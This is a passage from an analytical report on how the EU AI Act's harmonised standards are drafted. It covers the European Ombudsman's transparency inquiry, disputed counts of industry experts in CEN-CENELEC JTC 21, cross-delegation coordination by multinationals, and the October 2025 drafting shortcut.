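All these checks depend on the Commission, and outsiders can see little of the work it checks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, according to Euronews (2025). In May 2025 it then asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the Ombudsman.

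The observatory argued that, because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the way they are written must meet the EU's principles of openness and accountability. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. Specifically, it asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
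- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- make the minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups public;
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

In August the Commission's digital department responded to the request for documents, saying that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The observatory did not ask the department to review that answer. Anjinho had meanwhile taken up the complaint, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September.

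The Commission's reply to her explains why the affiliations are hard to find. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents on an online platform that requires a personal login, and a few Commission officials have access. For each expert, the platform shows only the national standards body that made the appointment. An engineer appointed by DIN appears under DIN, without the name of the company that pays the engineer's salary. National appointment therefore hides the information an outsider would need to judge whether one industry dominates the drafting.

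CEN and CENELEC's rules also keep working documents within the bodies that take part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent. In their answer, the two organisations said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. However, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

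The Commission defended this secrecy by arguing that *Public.Resource.Org* covers only standards the Commission has cited. A draft has no legal effect, so in its view neither the draft nor the minutes form part of EU law. It also argued that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished text. This is a plausible reason to withhold a draft, but it hardly applies to a list of the experts' employers, which is not sold. In its earlier answer to the observatory, the Commission also cited data protection. That would matter less if CEN and CENELEC published the number of experts from each company without naming the experts.

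The Commission rejected the expert-group rules mainly because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, this would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. The Commission added that disclosure might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that private organisations decide their own procedures. The conflict-of-interest argument is sound, but it does not apply to disclosure, because publishing an engineer's employer would not exclude the engineer. The Commission could support the observatory's request to publish members' employers without adopting the rest of the expert-group rules.

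In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the standardisation work. But she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards organisations more open.

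Her decision followed on 25 November, and the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises it. Anjinho found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent, and she suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to open theirs up.

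The finding weakens the claim that the Commission leaves CEN and CENELEC unsupervised. It doesn't address the objections by Ebers and by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius to the law's design, because an inquiry into maladministration examines only how an institution applies the law.

The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, although EU institutions usually do. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) puts the rate at 78%. The Commission's plans may also weaken its case for secrecy. Its October 2026 proposal would let companies use interim outputs of standardisation to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If companies could use a document this way before it was cited, the Commission could no longer argue that nothing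 before the finished standard has legal effect and that the public can therefore wait.

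## Who takes part in drafting the AI standards, and with what influence

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the employers of the experts in JTC 21, so outsiders cannot look up how many work for industry. Two attempts to count them reached opposite conclusions. Interviews with committee members suggest that the totals matter less than they seem to, because a few experts do most of the writing.

### Two headcounts with opposite results

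The 55% figure for companies and consultancies comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and counted people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or whom others clearly described as involved. It found a few more through conference pages and similar sources. The total of 143 people covers only part of the membership. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time, and CEN-CENELEC's web page on the committee, *Artificial intelligence*, gives a figure of over 300.

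| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The observatory's sample may contain too many consultants. They sell their knowledge of standards, so they gain more from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn than an engineer whose employer only wants someone to follow the drafts. The observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of expert advertise their membership more than others, but this difference in incentives makes that doubtful.

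The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025, which covered the experts' nationality, gender and interests, among other things. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The results are on the committee's closed platform, and the Commission gave neither a response rate nor a share for each group.

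This reversed the Commission's earlier position. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written two months before the questionnaire, acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed in the meantime, or trade union experts may have been more likely than software company experts to fill in a questionnaire about inclusiveness.

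Classification may also explain the difference. The observatory counted consultants as part of industry, whereas a self-employed consultant answering the questionnaire might have chosen "independent". Moving all 24 consultants out of industry cuts its share of the observatory's sample from 55% to 38%. Consultants, academics and civil society would then make up 42%, and the Commission's four groups would exceed half if at least 12 of the 29 "others" also belonged to them. Differences in classification alone could therefore reverse the majority, but determining whether they did would require the questionnaire's categories.

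For the French doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) looked up the 218 people registered in Working Group 4, which is drafting the trustworthiness standards. Three in four were classed as "private", but this label covers everyone outside government and universities, including consumer groups, trade unions and standards bodies. Multinational companies employed almost a third.

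### Who does the work

None of these figures shows how many hours the experts work, how much of the text they write or how much influence they have in their mirror committees. ETUC's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the questionnaire included a question about time, but gives no results.

Gornet and a colleague came closer to answering these questions by interviewing 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. The experts came from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. Ten had joined through AFNOR, the French national standards body, so the results draw heavily on French experience.

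One interviewee estimated that only about 15 people were active across all the working groups. Most of the others read the emails, attended occasionally and reported back to their employers. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. These are personal estimates, but if they are even roughly right, a majority among 300 registered experts may be a poor measure of influence.

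Time and money largely determine who can be active. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts. The head of one small firm spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Academics told Gornet that they worked overtime, struggled to pay for travel and risked their careers, because a standard does not name its authors and universities reward publications. Large companies pay staff to do this work and often send several people, who can split the meetings.

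*Making digital regulation work* (2025) found from interviews with 23 companies that large firms also outweigh small ones. The two do not always want the same standard, and a headcount that puts both under "industry" hides this. A small-firm expert told Gornet that small companies usually prefer specific instructions. Large companies have the resources to work out their own way of complying, and several interviewees accused them of keeping the text vague.

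Vagueness was a concern before the Act passed. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed standards experts and civil society organisations for its 2023 paper and predicted a "regulatory gap", in which neither the Act nor the standards would answer the hard political questions. Gornet later found JTC 21 writing "high-level requirements" that set no thresholds. Large companies wanted this, and so did some civil society experts, who thought that standards should not set limits on fundamental rights and asked for transparency about companies' choices instead. The push for more technical detail came from academic computer scientists. A larger civil society presence would therefore not necessarily produce a standard with a maximum error gap.

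### One company in several delegations

Voting by country makes most sense if experts from different countries represent different interests. Multinational companies complicate this, because they can join the national standards body in every country where they have a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told the observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

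An anonymous expert told the observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and expressed similar opinions, and that all of them had the same line manager. One of Gornet's interviewees also described seven people from different countries, all on one team at one company, objecting to a proposal within ten seconds. The stories are so alike that they may come from the same person, so they should not be counted as two incidents. However, two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour. The evidence is enough to show that companies coordinate across delegations, but not how often they do it or whether it has ever changed a national vote.

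The tactic can work without changing any votes, because working groups decide by consensus. Seven objections from seven countries look like broad opposition and can stop a proposal before any country votes on it. Most working groups now ask experts to show who employs them at meetings, according to one of Gornet's interviewees. This makes coordination easier to spot, although a consultant can name the consultancy and leave out the client.

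Company employees also lead some delegations. The observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, not their employer's. But plenary debates often depart from the plan, and the head then has to improvise within the country's general position.

The mirror committees look no more balanced than JTC 21. In the French committee on AI, more than half the members come from industry and 4% from civil society, by the observatory's count. In the British one, two of the 89 members come from civil society. In the Dutch one, 30 of 52 come from industry, and branches of Philips outnumber civil society organisations. These are three of the few committees that publish their member lists, so others may differ. But the French and British civil society shares are well below the 9% in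 the observatory's JTC 21 sample, which counts against CEN and CENELEC's argument that national bodies already balance the interests.

National bodies could recruit more widely, but many countries have no office or contact person for small firms, societal groups or academia. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), a survey on standardisation in general, found none in eight of the 14 member states that answered.

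Some of Gornet's interviewees wanted to change the national delegation principle. One would treat each multinational as a separate country, with a single voice and no place in the national bodies. Another suggested separate delegations for large foreign companies, small firms and academics. The first idea would end the seven-hands tactic, but it could also apply to small firms with offices in two countries, and mirror committees would lose some of their most experienced members. The interviewee who proposed it thought it would require an entirely new standards organisation.

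Nor do large companies always act as a bloc. Gornet notes that Chinese companies sometimes join academics to stop American proposals.

### The positions and money of the Annex III organisations

The four Annex III organisations have no vote in JTC 21, but they have more influence than this suggests. SBS, which represents small firms, convenes Working Group 2, which is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and an ANEC representative recently became co-chair. ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the AI work from a distance.

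A convenor runs the discussion and helps the group reach agreement, which gives SBS some control over the agenda and the pace, but the editor compiles the comments and directs the writing of the draft. In early 2025, JTC 21's editor for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, was a Microsoft employee who had already edited it at the international level.

EU grants pay for much of this participation. The European Commission gives these yearly averages, which cover standardisation on every subject, not just AI:

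- SBS: €1.65 million
- ANEC: €1.37 million
- ECOS: €833,000
- ETUC: €366,000

Together these grants come to about €4.2 million a year. ECOS's average is well below the €1.5 million it received in 2024, probably because its earlier grants were smaller. The Commission says EU funding covers most of the organisations' costs. But ETUC must cover every standard that affects workers with its €366,000, and its representative in JTC 21 told the observatory that consolidating feedback and attending meetings is a full-time job.

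Much of the text originates outside JTC 21, a problem that funding does not solve. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, have their own AI committee, and the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join it. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that 80% of JTC 21's experts also work there. According to the observatory, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. An ANEC expert may therefore see a text only after companies have settled most of it in the international committee.

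### The dispute over quality management

Large companies suffered their clearest known defeat over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked in both committees told the observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to make it Europe's standard for quality management under the AI Act. Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act. They eventually agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, which led to a separate standard, EN 18286. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

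It is harder to say whose views prevailed. The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, and JTC 21's chair at the time also thought it a poor fit. Civil society experts told the observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but neither its report nor Gornet's thesis links a particular clause to them. Their influence is plausible but undocumented, partly because the working documents are confidential.

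Commission officials may have had more influence. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry at first opposed a single framework standard on trustworthiness, and that the standard went ahead with the Commission's support. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) found that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, including by actively participating in working-group discussions on fundamental rights. Convincing these officials is probably one of the best options for a group without a vote, because the Commission can later refuse to cite the standard.

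### The shortcut of October 2025

By April 2025, the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC did not expect to finish them until 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). At a joint meeting on 14–16 October, their Technical Boards adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

First, JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry. Second, if the countries approved a draft at the Enquiry, there would be no Formal Vote. JTC 21 would deal with the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

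Suppose ANEC points out during the Enquiry that a test in the accuracy standard gives misleading results, and everyone in JTC 21 agrees. Under the normal procedure, the committee corrects the test and the countries vote on the corrected text. Under the shortcut, if enough countries have voted yes, the standard is published with the faulty test, which is corrected only in the next version. If the Commission cites the first version, providers can use it to obtain a presumption of conformity until then.

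Under the shortcut, national standards bodies lose their second vote and the chance to see the revised text before they decide. If DIN, the German body, finds a fault, it must either approve a text it wants changed or vote no. Groups without a vote lose more, because commenting was their last formal chance to change the text before publication. To have a fault corrected in time, they must now persuade enough national mirror committees to reject the whole draft.

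The drafting group also reduces the influence of working group members, at least over the six drafts. An expert from ETUC or a small firm can still comment on the finished text but no longer helps to write it, unless they are also in the drafting group. The announcement does not name the group's members. Choosing people who are already active saves time but favours those whose employers have paid for their participation.

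CEN and CENELEC had anticipated such concerns, saying that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, that the working groups would still see every draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported the decision. About 200 people registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, where Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

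The drafting process had a real problem, as the risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider how the group had dealt with comments, according to ETUC. A small drafting group could also help the weaker participants. One of Gornet's interviewees described how a company can spend three hours on a single paragraph until the other experts give up and leave. This is harder when the company's staff can only comment on a finished draft.

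Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance, and a tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline and getting the technical content right. The shortcut could not have met that deadline, since its target was the last quarter of 2026.

As an added safeguard, the Commission promised to assess all the requested standards before they went to the Enquiry. This can catch a legal defect early, and the Commission had already sent the cybersecurity draft back for extensive rewriting. But the assessment comes before the public has commented, so officials may not yet know about a fault that outsiders would notice.

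The drafts progressed at different speeds. The Enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. JTC 21 planned to send the two trustworthiness drafts to Enquiry in January and February, and hoped to send the conformity assessment draft by February. The drafts on datasets and bias were at an earlier stage. In late October, a year after the decision, only EN 18286 had been cited in the Official Journal.

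By then legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type, which weakened the main reason for the hurry. JTC 21 may now have time to deal with the Enquiry comments on unfinished drafts before they are published.
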